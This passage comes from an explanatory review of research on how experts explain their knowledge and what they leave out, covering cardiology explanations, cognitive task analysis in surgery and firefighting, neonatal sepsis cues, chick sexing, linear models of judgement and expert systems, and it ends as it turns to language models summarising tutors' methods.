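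This is evidence against Hinds and colleagues' view that the experts' abstract concepts produced the transfer in their circuit experiment. Experts' explanations tend to be both abstract and coherent, and in the medical study only coherence seemed to matter. A statistical adjustment is weaker evidence than an experiment, though, because coherent writers may also be better in ways that nobody measured. But Lachner and Nückles cite earlier experiments in which researchers made texts more coherent and readers processed the revised versions more actively.

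The choice of explanations is a more serious limitation. For the experiment with 68 students, Lachner and Nückles picked the two most coherent explanations by cardiologists, which had 1 and 3 fragments, and the two least coherent by medical students, which had 8 each. The gap between the pairs is six fragments on average, twice the gap in the full set of 12. A typical cardiologist would therefore probably have a smaller advantage over a typical medical student than the experiment found. With only two writers in each group, one person's skill at explaining could also strongly affect the averages.

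Lachner and Nückles published a fuller account in a journal in 2015, covering two studies with 166 students in all. Its figures for transfer and factual knowledge, as Nückles presents them, match those from the 68 students. Those students therefore seem to be among the 166, so the 2015 account shouldn't count as a further replication.

### Watching an expert at work

Experts can also teach by letting learners see what they do. In *Example-based learning*, Boekhout, van Gog and colleagues (2010) studied how physiotherapy students learn to take a patient's history by asking about the complaint and its background. The students were given worked examples that recorded how either expert physiotherapists or third-year students had actually performed the task. Worked examples in textbooks usually present an ideal solution written for teaching instead.

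Boekhout and colleagues randomly assigned 134 first-year and second-year students to study two examples from either experts or third-year students. In both years, students who had studied the experts' examples did better on the transfer test, although the researchers had expected the better kind of example to depend on how advanced the reader was. According to Lachner and Nückles, the two groups did about equally well on the knowledge that the examples taught directly.

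An expert who supplies such an example doesn't have to know why the method works or remember learning it. The physiotherapist only has to question a patient well. This avoids much of the problem of access, at least when learners can observe the important steps, as they can with questions to a patient. It would help less with the decisions a surgeon makes silently.

Learners may respond to the person teaching as well as to the content. Hoogerheide, van Wermeskerken and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from video modeling examples*, kept the content of instructional videos the same and found that adults were more effective models than the learners' peers. When learners can see who is teaching, then, an expert may succeed partly because they seem worth listening to. That can't explain the results of the word game, because its players knew nothing about their advisers.

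### What teachers explain when the situation changes

How people explain depends partly on what they think the learner needs. Nückles describes a 2016 study, also with Lachner, that compared mathematics professors with experienced school teachers. The professors knew more mathematics and said more about why each step of a solution works, while the teachers spent more of their explanations on the steps themselves. To explain the formula for a triangle's area, ½ × base × height, a teacher might tell pupils to measure the base and height and put them into the formula. An explanation of why the formula works would add that the height divides the triangle into two parts, each half of a rectangle, so the triangle has half the area of the two rectangles together.

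The teachers may have known the reasons even though they didn't explain them. In a later experiment, 54 experienced mathematics teachers read a comic that asked them to imagine teaching either a mathematics club or a course preparing pupils for their final school exam, and then all wrote an explanation of the same problem. Those who had imagined the club gave more reasons and fewer bare procedures. The teachers evidently could explain the reasons, but left more of them out when they had an exam in mind. Some of what looks like an inability to explain may therefore be a judgement, right or wrong, about what the learner will need.

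People can also learn to write more coherently without becoming more expert. Lachner, Nückles and a colleague gave student teachers a lesson on coherence and had them write an explanation. Some then revised theirs using a computer-drawn map of how the concepts in it were connected. When all the student teachers later explained a new topic without help, those who had received the map left fewer gaps between sentences and organised the whole better. The experiment measured the quality of the explanations, not what anyone learned from them, but if coherence is what makes experts' explanations useful, intermediates could acquire some of that advantage with fairly little training.

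### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Who gave the instruction | What learners could do with the material taught | What they could do on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levari and colleagues | Better and worse players | No difference | Not tested |
| Hinds and colleagues | Experts and beginners | Better after learning from beginners | Better after learning from experts |
| Boekhout and colleagues | Physiotherapists and third-year students | No reliable difference | Better after learning from experts |
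| Lachner and Nückles | Cardiologists and fifth-year students | No reliable difference | Better after learning from experts |

In all three experiments with a transfer test, learners taught by experts did better on it. Less skilled teachers had a clear advantage only in the wiring experiment, and only on the circuit that their instructions described. A beginner's concrete instructions are most useful when the learner will do exactly the same task. In Word Scramble, the board changes every round, so nobody can tell the next player where the words are. This may be why the weaker players' advice was no better than the top performers', even though the learners went straight back to the same game.

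The experts in these experiments also differed widely in experience. The best Word Scramble players had played for a few minutes, while the cardiologists had practised medicine for two decades. The experts had an advantage as teachers in cardiology but not in Word Scramble, as would be expected if that advantage comes from having organised a large body of knowledge. The less skilled teachers differed almost as much. Hinds's beginners had only just learned to wire the circuit, so they could easily remember what had confused them, whereas a fifth-year medical student has had years to forget. None of these experiments compared recent beginners, intermediates and experts as teachers of the same task, so it is unclear whether intermediates combine the strengths of the other two groups or lack both.

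The time learners have probably matters as well. Lachner and Nückles gave their students 25 minutes with a text that takes about a minute to read, which left plenty of time to work out the missing steps. A Word Scramble player with ten suggestions had to apply them under a time limit. Experts' explanations may help more when learners can go back over them, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this. Researchers would have to give the same explanation to learners with different amounts of time.

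The claim that experts explain badly is therefore too broad. It holds up best when a novice has to complete one task straight away, and someone who learned that task last week may then teach it better than an engineer. When a learner has to understand a subject and deal with new cases, these results favour the expert. They also weaken the assumption that an expert's omissions always harm the learner. The cardiologists left out twice as many causal steps as the students, but their readers still learned more that they could use. However, those readers were university students who knew some biology, and a patient's family might not have been able to follow explanations with the same omissions.

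Most of this evidence concerns knowledge that the experts could put into words, such as how an infection damages a heart valve, rather than intuitive skills, such as recognising the faint murmur of a damaged valve through a stethoscope. The physiotherapy experiment comes closest to testing an intuitive skill, which the experts taught by demonstration.

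## Interview studies of what experts leave out

Learners can't see some of the decisions behind skilled work, such as a surgeon's judgement of how hard it is safe to push. To recover these decisions and the cues behind them, researchers use cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews and observations. According to Militello's *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (2026), the term appeared in the late 1970s, when machines were taking over repetitive physical work and analysts who recorded only what workers visibly did were missing more and more of the job. There are now over a hundred versions of the method.

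### From one incident to a shared list

The best-known interview method is the critical decision method, which the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed in the 1980s. The expert chooses a difficult incident that they handled themselves and discusses it with the interviewer for up to two hours. The interview focuses on one incident because experts tend to give a textbook answer when asked how they do their job.

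One of the firefighters Klein interviewed, a lieutenant, described a fire at the back of a one-storey house. His crew sprayed water into the kitchen, where the fire seemed to be, but the flames roared back. They withdrew to the living room, and the lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong. He ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the living room floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he hadn't known about, and he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

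The second step is to put the events on a timeline and mark each point where the expert's view of the situation changed or where they could have acted differently. Here the important point is the order to leave. The interviewer then returns to each marked point and asks questions, called probes, such as what the expert noticed, what they expected to happen next, what else they considered, and what a less experienced person might have done. The lieutenant recalled that the fire had not reacted to water as a small kitchen fire should, that the living room was too hot, and that it was strangely quiet for so much heat. A fire under the floor would explain all three, because the heat rose while the floor muffled the noise.

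A new lieutenant could learn these cues, unlike extrasensory perception. But the lieutenant in the incident was interviewed after he found out about the basement, so the explanation may partly be a theory of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described. Militello cites research in which people gave the same account of an incident three and five months after the first interview. This suggests that they remembered the events reliably, but people can also repeat a mistaken explanation consistently.

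Klein's team interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years' experience on average. At about four in five of the 156 decision points they studied, the commanders recognised the kind of situation they were in and took the first workable action that came to mind. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making; his team had expected the commanders to compare at least two options before acting. If a commander has time, he imagines carrying out the action and changes it only if he foresees a problem. So when an interviewer asks which alternatives he rejected, he often has none to describe.

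To teach from such interviews, researchers usually have to merge several experts' accounts and check the result. Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, interviewed six trauma surgeons separately about one procedure. Each surgeon corrected the write-up of their own interview, the researchers combined the six documents, and all six surgeons then reviewed the combined version. *Trauma simulation training* (2018) describes a stricter method, used for an operation to fix a broken thigh bone with a metal rod. Three surgeons gave separate accounts, voted on each step that at least one of them had left out, and then met in person. The final list included only the steps that all three accepted.

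The choice of rule matters because experts differ. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* reports on 64 interviews with anaesthetists who had handled simulated emergencies, and they interpreted and managed the same case in different ways. A list that includes everyone's steps may describe a procedure that nobody follows, while a list of only the steps they all share omits anything that only the best surgeon does. Studies also don't agree on how many experts to use. Some surgical studies use three, whereas *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* describes more than 15 as typical and allows three to six months for the work.

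### What three good teachers didn't mention

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three colorectal surgeons at the University of Southern California as each taught a colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known in their department as outstanding teachers. The researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, then asked them to describe the procedure again, adding anything they had missed. One researcher then went through the films with them in a cognitive task analysis and used the interviews to list 26 essential steps and, separately, the decisions involved. The team compared both lists with what the surgeons had said while teaching.

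| | Steps named ("what to do") | Steps explained ("how to do it") | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The most thorough surgeon explained how to do half of the steps, and the least thorough explained about a quarter. The paper's methods section gives 14 decisions, but its appendix lists 16, and the percentages fit 16 better. If 16 is correct, the surgeons described 7, 4 and 6 of them. One decision on the list was how much the doctor can push without causing harm, which a beginner would badly want to know.

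A later study at the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), improved on this design. It used films of three experts teaching the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers also interviewed three other surgeons to help draw up the list, so it no longer depended only on the experts whose teaching they were judging. The experts omitted 71 per cent of the items of clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13 per cent of the time.

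The 73 per cent is a rough figure because the list contained only five decisions. The three experts could have mentioned 15 between them, and they omitted 11.

The same experts described the operation in interviews. Before the interviewer began to probe, they mentioned an average of 20 of the 46 items on the full list, or 44 per cent. With probing, this rose to 31, or 66 per cent.

### Where the 70 per cent comes from

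Writers on medical training often say that experts leave out about 70 per cent of what they know. Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer (2019), in *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, write that medical experts typically fail to describe about 70 per cent of the critical decisions in a task when they explain it to novices. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* includes a similar claim, that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30 per cent of their automated decisions and strategies.

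The number matches a result in Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*. They asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery in the thigh. Four surgeons described the procedure from memory, five had instruments and visual aids, and one, chosen at random, went through a cognitive task analysis. An eleventh surgeon approved the protocol produced from that interview. The four who described the procedure from memory omitted nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decision steps.

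The figure covers decisions, not everything the surgeons knew. It comes from a handful of surgeons who were talking to a researcher about one operation, not teaching it. The standard of completeness came largely from one colleague, so a surgeon who did the operation differently could score lower for describing their own method accurately.

Clark and colleagues report another figure of 70 per cent, which is easy to confuse with this one. They found that the cognitive task analysis was about 70 per cent *more* complete and accurate than the other descriptions. If an ordinary description contains 50 correct items, one that is 70 per cent more complete contains 85, so the ordinary description lacks 35 of the 85, or 41 per cent.

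Experts seem to omit a lot when they describe a procedure, and to omit decisions more often than actions. But the surgical studies don't establish what percentage experts omit in general. Even among three colonoscopists in one hospital, the proportion of steps they explained varied by a factor of two.

### Lost or only unsaid?

Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automatisation and write that experts have "literally lost access" to what they do. Their own checklist is evidence against a literal loss, because they built it from interviews with the same three surgeons, and at least one of them must have been able to report each item when questioned. In the airway study, probing brought out an average of 11 more items per expert. Those experts had not lost the knowledge, or could at least recover it. It was closer to what Collins called relational tacit knowledge, which people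 could state but don't.

On the other hand, a list made from interviews can't include a cue that none of the experts can report. If fielders made a checklist for catching a ball, it would leave out the changing angle of their gaze, and their descriptions would be scored as complete without it. The surgical studies may therefore exaggerate how much reportable knowledge is out of experts' reach, while missing the knowledge that experts can't report.

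Merging experts' accounts into one list can also make an expert seem to have omitted steps that they never use. Suppose three surgeons each use ten steps, six that all three share and four that only that surgeon uses. The merged list has 6 + 3 × 4 = 18 steps. A surgeon who correctly describes all ten of their own steps scores 10 out of 18, or 56 per cent, and seems to have left out nearly half of the procedure. If the list included only the six shared steps, the same surgeon would score 100 per cent. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing what each surgeon says with what that surgeon does on film.

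Some omissions in the colonoscopy study have ordinary explanations. The list of steps included obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment worked, which a surgeon may consider too obvious to mention. The decision whether to remove a growth with a heated or an unheated wire loop arises only if the patient has a growth, and the researchers filmed each surgeon only once, with one patient. They also scored only what the surgeons said, although a resident also learns something by seeing how the surgeon holds the instrument.

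The instructions to be thorough make it less likely that the surgeons simplified on purpose to spare the beginners, but they don't rule it out, because the surgeons were treating a patient at the same time and the residents watching had little experience of the procedure. The airway study provides a better test. Across its three categories, the experts mentioned about 18 of the 46 items while teaching, compared with 20 when they described the operation to an interviewer who didn't probe. If they had been holding back for the learners' sake, they should have said much more to the interviewer.

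The scoring is also open to doubt, because someone has to judge whether a remark like "ease it round the bend" explains how to do a step or only names it. Sullivan and colleagues had one analyst, so they could not check whether a second would have given the same scores.

None of these surgical studies asked less experienced surgeons to teach the same procedure, so they can't show that expertise causes the omissions. A second-year resident might leave out just as much, or more. Lachner and colleagues' comparison of cardiologists with medical students is better evidence that omissions grow with experience, though the cardiologists' readers still learned more.

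### Signs of infection that weren't in the textbooks

Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method to interview experienced neonatal intensive care nurses about particular babies and what the nurses had noticed. Premature babies can die quickly from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and some nurses seemed able to spot it early. Zehnder and colleagues report that 36 per cent of the cues the nurses had used to identify early sepsis correctly were in neither the medical literature nor the training materials. They included poor muscle tone, swelling and a look that the nurses called "sick eyes". Educators later added the new cues to textbooks and training.

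This result is more impressive than a list of omitted steps, because the interviews produced knowledge new to the field. Militello adds that a separate group of nurses judged the findings accurate, useful and specific.

Agreement among nurses does not show that the cues work. Interviews about babies with sepsis can show that a sign was present in those babies, but not how often it appears in healthy ones. Suppose 1 baby in 20 has sepsis, and a sign appears in 80 per cent of babies with sepsis and 20 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 babies, 40 with sepsis and 190 without will show the sign, so only about one in six babies who show it is infected. A nurse who remembers the 40 will rate the sign highly. To find the real rates, nurses would have to record the signs before anyone knew the blood test results.

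Militello later helped a children's hospital in Cincinnati build a course from interviews of this kind. The team interviewed 14 doctors, from interns to senior staff, and collected 23 incidents. They found that doctors judged a patient's circulation by several signs, including the temperature of the hands and feet. Training simulations rarely reproduced that sign, so the trainers wrapped a mannequin's hands and feet in ice. They also let its condition worsen slowly, because the interviews had shown how easily doctors miss sepsis while the signs are still slight.

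Eighteen doctors each went through three of the simulations to test whether they called for real skill. The doctors recognised sepsis in only 19 of the 54 attempts. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experienced doctors as for novices, but the confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the study can't rule out that novices are equally good at it. Staff at the hospital believe that residents have improved since the course began. They also report a series of missed cases on units that had no residents covering them and whose staff had not taken the course. Those units differed from the others in too many ways to show whether the course made the difference, and the hospital has not run a trial.

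### Do learners do better with the fuller account?

Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn an emergency airway operation from either the department's usual lecture or a version based on interviews with six surgeons. Both groups saw a demonstration and practised on a model with feedback. Surgeons who did not know which group each learner belonged to then watched them perform the operation and scored it out of 19. The interview-based group averaged 17.75 and the usual-lecture group 15.14, a difference of about one standard deviation. The groups did not differ reliably on a written test of knowledge.

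Part of the gain may have come from something other than the experts' hidden knowledge. The two groups had different instructors, and the one who taught the interview-based version was one of the surgeons who had supplied its content. Learners in that group also practised with a printed aid made from the checklist that examiners used to score both groups, so they should have scored higher on it. A stronger test would have measured something that doesn't depend on the checklist, such as how quickly the learner got air into the model's lungs.

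DaRosa, Rogers and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of a structured skills laboratory curriculum on surgery residents' intraoperative decision-making*, found the reverse pattern in a randomised trial of training for keyhole gall bladder removal at several hospitals. Residents who took a course based on cognitive task analysis scored higher on a written exam about decisions and errors, but did no better when they performed the operation on an animal model. This would make sense if experts in interviews can describe their decisions more readily than the feel of the instruments. But then it's hard to see why Campbell and colleagues found a difference in performance and not in knowledge, unless the printed aid and the checklist were responsible.

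In the trial of the thigh-bone operation, 22 medical students used either the interview-based tool or a standard technique manual over a week. Both groups spent a little under an hour studying, and those with the tool scored 10 to 21 percentage points higher on the four parts of a test. But the tool included narrated film of a real operation as well as the experts' decisions, and the students took the test by answering questions and swiping a screen. According to *Trauma simulation training*, nobody had yet tested whether the tool improved performance in the operating theatre.

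In a meta-analysis whose result Zehnder and colleagues cite, Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined controlled studies from several fields and found an average advantage of g = 0.871 for instruction based on cognitive task analysis. Hedges's g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage this large puts the average learner taught this way ahead of about 81 per cent of the comparison group. But there were few controlled studies to combine, and the effect varied widely with the interview method and the kind of training, so a hospital planning one particular course can't expect the average advantage.

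Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants and found even larger effects. Surgical trainees taught this way outscored those who had ordinary training by 1.36 standard deviations on knowledge and 2.06 on technique. An effect of two standard deviations would put the average trainee ahead of about 98 per cent of those who had ordinary training, which is large enough that it should arouse suspicion. Edwards and colleagues had some concern about bias, partly because the researchers who ran the studies had not made their plans available, so readers can't tell whether they reported only their best results.

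Only one of the 12 studies reported on the care of real patients. New doctors who had taken a course on placing a tube in a large vein performed the procedure better than a group who had taken no laboratory course. They caused no complications, while the other group caused two. The course was mostly hands-on practice, so we can't separate the value of the interviews from the value of practising on a model first.

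In the two trials of technique that enrolled only medical students, interview-based training made no difference. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some surgical experience before they can use the experts' finer points. If so, the training was poorly matched to these students.

Most of these trials compare a carefully prepared course with an ordinary one, and careful preparation alone may help. To isolate the effect of the interviews, researchers could give two groups the same teacher, materials and practice, and change only whether the text came from what experts volunteered or from what they said when probed. The work takes enough time to justify such a trial. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that a trained analyst needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise.

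### One minute of instruction on sexing chicks

Chick sexing is a striking example of a skill that an interview made teachable. Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males on the day they hatch, long before the sexes look different. A professional sexer squeezes the chick to open its vent and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. Good sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour and get more than 98 per cent right. Yet *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide.

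For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar went to see Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks in 50 years. Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 photographs on and off for almost two decades without working out how to tell the sexes apart. The researchers asked Carlson to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they noticed for themselves that the bump there was usually rounded outwards in males and flat or hollow in females. They drew the shapes for Carlson, who agreed that this was the difference.

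They then tested the rule on 36 students and university staff with no experience of chicks. Everyone sorted the 18 photographs by sex. Half of them then read a page of instructions, which took about a minute, and sorted the pictures again in a new order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5 to 84 per cent. The others sorted the pictures again without instructions, and their accuracy fell from 59 to 54 per cent. The two groups came from different universities, so assignment was not random, but they started at almost the same level and finished 30 percentage points apart.

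Five professional sexers averaged 72 per cent on the same pictures, lower than the novices who had just read the instructions. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and none of the professionals had seen photographs of this kind before. They were used to live birds, whose shape they can bring out by varying the pressure of their fingers.

The pattern of errors is better evidence than the averages that the rule captures something the professionals use. Before the instructions, how hard novices found each picture correlated only weakly with how hard professionals found it (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82. One photograph made a female's hollow bump look rounded, and all five professionals called it a male.

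Some chick sexers had already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", so they could explain more than their reputation suggests. But none remembered seeing a simple diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked the results, and they estimated that it took them a little over two months to reach 95 per cent accuracy and more than three years to reach their best. They spent much of the later time learning rare types that the simple rule doesn't cover. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of such types could shorten this stage.

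The instructions also left out how to hold a chick and open its vent without hurting it, and a novice would need much more than the rule to earn a living. The instructed novices were about 90 per cent accurate, weighted by how common each type is. In the 1960s, one hatchery paid its sexers a cent for each correct chick and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 90 per cent accuracy, a sexer would have lost $2.60 on every hundred chicks, and breaking even required more than 97 per cent.

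## Rules inferred from experts' decisions instead of their explanations

An interview can only reveal what an expert is able to report. But a radiologist who can't say why a scan worries her still leaves a record of which scans she flagged. With enough of these decisions and the information she had for each, a researcher can look for a rule that reproduces them.

### Fitting a model to an expert's judgements

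Suppose an admissions tutor rates 100 applicants out of 10 after looking at their exam marks, references and essays. The researcher turns each of these cues into a number on a common scale, where 0 is the average applicant and 1 is one standard deviation better. A linear model then treats each rating as a weighted sum:

rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + error

The x's are the applicant's scores on the three cues, the b's are the weights the tutor seems to give them, and a is the rating of an average applicant. The error is the part of the rating that the sum fails to reproduce. The usual method, least squares regression, finds the weights that make the total of the squared errors as small as possible. Suppose it finds

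rating = 5 + 1.2 × exam + 0.6 × reference + 0.1 × essay

The exam then counts twice as much as the reference, and the essay hardly counts, even if the tutor sincerely says that essays matter most. For an applicant with an average essay, an exam mark one standard deviation above average and a reference one below, the model predicts 5 + 1.2 − 0.6 = 5.6. If the tutor gave this applicant a 7, the error is 1.4. Perhaps the tutor was in a good mood, or the file mentioned a long illness that the researcher didn't code.

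The weights needn't describe how the tutor decides. A weighted sum might predict most of the ratings even if the tutor doesn't add anything up, but first rejects everyone with poor marks and only then reads the references.

### The lens model equation

To find out whether the ratings are any good, the researcher fits a second model, with the same cues, to whatever the tutor was trying to predict, such as the students' final marks. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared the cues to a lens, because a judge sees the outcome only through them. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the equation that connects the two models, which Ledyard Tucker published in 1964:

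rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

All five terms are correlations:

| Term | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| rₐ | Accuracy | How closely the judgements follow the true outcomes |
| Rₑ | Predictability of the environment | How closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the outcomes |
| Rₛ | Consistency | How closely the judge's ratings follow the weighted sum fitted to them |
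| G | Matching | How well the predictions of the two models agree |
| C | Unmodelled knowledge | How well the errors of the two models agree |

Suppose the tutor gives each cue the weight that best predicts the outcome (G = 1) and knows nothing useful beyond the cues (C = 0). If predictability is 0.7 and consistency is 0.8, the tutor's accuracy is 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A model fitted to the tutor's decisions is more accurate, at 0.70, because its consistency is 1. It applies the same weights every time, unaffected by the tutor's moods, tiredness and lapses of attention.

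In general, the accuracy of a judge's model is G × Rₑ. Psychologists call replacing a judge with such a model *bootstrapping*. A judge can still do better than the model by knowing something the cues leave out. If the tutor notices illnesses and other circumstances that affect the final marks, C might be 0.5. The second half of the equation is then 0.5 × 0.71 × 0.6 = 0.21, which raises the tutor's accuracy to 0.77. If the other values stay the same, the tutor is more accurate than the model whenever C is above about 0.33.

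### How models compare with the people they copy

Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) tested this with 29 clinical psychologists, some still in training, who had judged from a personality questionnaire whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's judgements and compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. The psychologists' average accuracy was 0.28 and their models' was 0.31. But a formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached about 0.46, which implies that matching was only about 0.31 ÷ 0.46 = 0.67. Perfect consistency would have improved the psychologists' accuracy only slightly, because they were using the wrong weights.

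Karelaia and Hogarth combined results from 259 task environments in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. The version published as *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) covers 249 environments. On average, the judges' accuracy was 0.55 and that of their models 0.64. Matching averaged 0.81 and consistency 0.80. The models' accuracy was calculated from the equation, not by testing them on new cases, so the figure probably overstates it somewhat.

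In these data, experts were no more accurate than novices. They matched the environment less well (0.68 compared with 0.83), but their tasks were less predictable. After Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for task differences, experts and novices matched it about equally well, and experts were more consistent. Unmodelled knowledge averaged 0.17 in experts' tasks and 0.03 in novices'. This is partly because many laboratory tasks contain nothing useful beyond the listed cues. But the difference also suggests that experts notice things researchers haven't thought to record, and a rule fitted only to the recorded cues would lose that part of their skill.

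In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) analysed 35 studies, leaving out any in which the judges received feedback. Models again did better overall. Karelaia and Hogarth had found that the models' advantage shrank as judges became more expert, but Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear sign of this. In most of their studies of experts, judge and model differed by less than 0.1, and sometimes the judge did better. Sixteen insurance managers were better than their models, by 0.08, at predicting which salesmen would succeed. Ten clinicians who estimated people's IQ from their responses to inkblots beat their models by at least 0.14. But five students beat theirs by 0.19 on the same task, so clinical experience can't explain the advantage.

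A faithful model also copies the expert's mistakes. Hillel Einhorn reported in 1972 on three pathologists who examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated nine features of each slide and then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting survival, and according to Kaufmann and Wittmann, models of the pathologists did no better. Yet a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the nine features did predict survival. The pathologists could see the relevant signs but combined them badly. Even a skilful interview about how they judged severity would have produced an invalid rule.

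### Do the fitted weights contain the expertise?

A successful model may not have captured the expert's hidden knowledge. In 1974, Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan replaced the fitted weights with random ones, making sure only that each cue counted in the right direction. On Goldberg's task, the random models averaged 0.30, almost the same as the models of the psychologists, and a model that weighted every cue equally reached 0.34.

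This happens because cues often overlap. If applicants with good marks also tend to have good references, someone who counts the marks double will rank them in much the same order as someone who counts the references double. The psychologists mostly contributed the choice of cues and whether each one counted for or against. A beginner may lack this knowledge, but an expert can usually state it in an interview.

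The overlap makes it harder to test whether experts can report how much weight they give each cue. Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed comparisons of stated and inferred weights in 1971 and found that people tend to overstate their reliance on minor cues and understate their reliance on a few major ones. In a 1972 study of 13 stockbrokers by Slovic and two colleagues, the more experienced brokers described their own weights less accurately. This would fit the idea that practice makes people less aware of how they decide, but with so few brokers the result could easily be chance.

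If two cues nearly always agree, a regression can't show which one the judge is using, so a broker who truthfully says that he goes by profits may appear to go by sales. Barry Reilly and Michael Doherty also found, in work published in 1989 and 1992, that many students could pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's. These students evidently had some knowledge of their own policy that the usual questions hadn't brought out. Together with the high correlations that Morris and colleagues found for choices between homes, this suggests that people know more about how they make deliberate judgements from a list of cues than the older studies indicated. Those studies are still reasonable evidence that people think they use more information than they do.

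For teaching, an accurate account of the expert's weights may matter less than an accurate account of the task. Karelaia and Hogarth compared kinds of feedback in studies where people practised a prediction task, typically for about 100 trials. Learners improved more when they were told how the cues related to the outcome. Seeing their own weights, or learning only whether each prediction had been right, had no apparent benefit. Most of the tasks were simple laboratory ones, so the finding may not extend to trainee doctors. But where outcomes are on record, a teacher can derive the rule from them without the expert's weights.

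### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Engineers who built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s usually relied on what experts told them. According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, the first such program was DENDRAL, which a Stanford University team developed to work out the structure of molecules from chemical measurements. It succeeded by combining a search through possible structures with explicit knowledge of chemistry. Later systems applied the same idea to medicine, engineering and business, with rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis".

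Obtaining the rules mostly meant interviewing specialists for months. The specialists forgot exceptions, disagreed with one another and revised their rules when they saw how the program applied them. Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's creators, called this problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

One explanation is that the experts lacked access to some of their own knowledge. Zou and Xu (2026), in *BC Protocol*, take this view and think better questioning can recover the steps that experts leave out. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues instead that if-then rules were the wrong form for the knowledge. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*, whose skill at cutting up an ox depends on many conditions at once. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends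 on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on how hard he has pushed. In Cheng's view, such knowledge could not be written down as separate rules even if the butcher were aware of all of it.

Cheng is right that a list of rules is a clumsy way to describe quantities that all affect one another, but he goes too far in concluding that the knowledge can't be written down in any form. Equations often describe such relationships. The formula for a cyclist's lean, for example, covers every combination of speed and bend. Cheng also cites the failure of expert systems as evidence that rules can't capture expertise. But those systems contained only the rules that interviewers had managed to collect, so they could just as well have failed because the interviews missed rules that experts use.

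An experiment with soybeans separates the two explanations better. In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky built two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. One set came from interviews with a plant pathologist, and a computer program derived the other from several hundred diagnosed plants. On new cases, the interview rules ranked the correct disease first 72 per cent of the time and the derived rules 98 per cent. Both sets consisted of explicit rules, so the interview rules can't have done worse because of their form. However, the experiment covered only one expert and one crop, and diagnosing a disease from spots on leaves suits if-then rules far better than butchery does. King describes an earlier program, Meta-DENDRAL, that also learned its rules from examples.

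### Guidance for tutors from what expert teachers wrote

Statistical models need someone to list the cues in advance, which is difficult when the expert's decision is a sentence. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could read experts' responses and write down the method behind them. It used Rose Wang and colleagues' collection of real online exchanges in which a pupil aged about 6 to 11 makes a maths mistake. For each mistake, the collection contains the novice tutor's original reply and the reply an experienced teacher would have given. In one exchange, the problem says that Mike has 4 cookies and eats 3, and the pupil answers that 10 are left. The novice wrote that it was a good try and gave the pupil a point. The expert suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

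Wang's team had also interviewed four expert tutors using cognitive task analysis and turned the interviews into a three-step method. The tutor identifies the type of error, chooses a strategy from a list of about ten, and identifies the intention behind it from another list of about ten.

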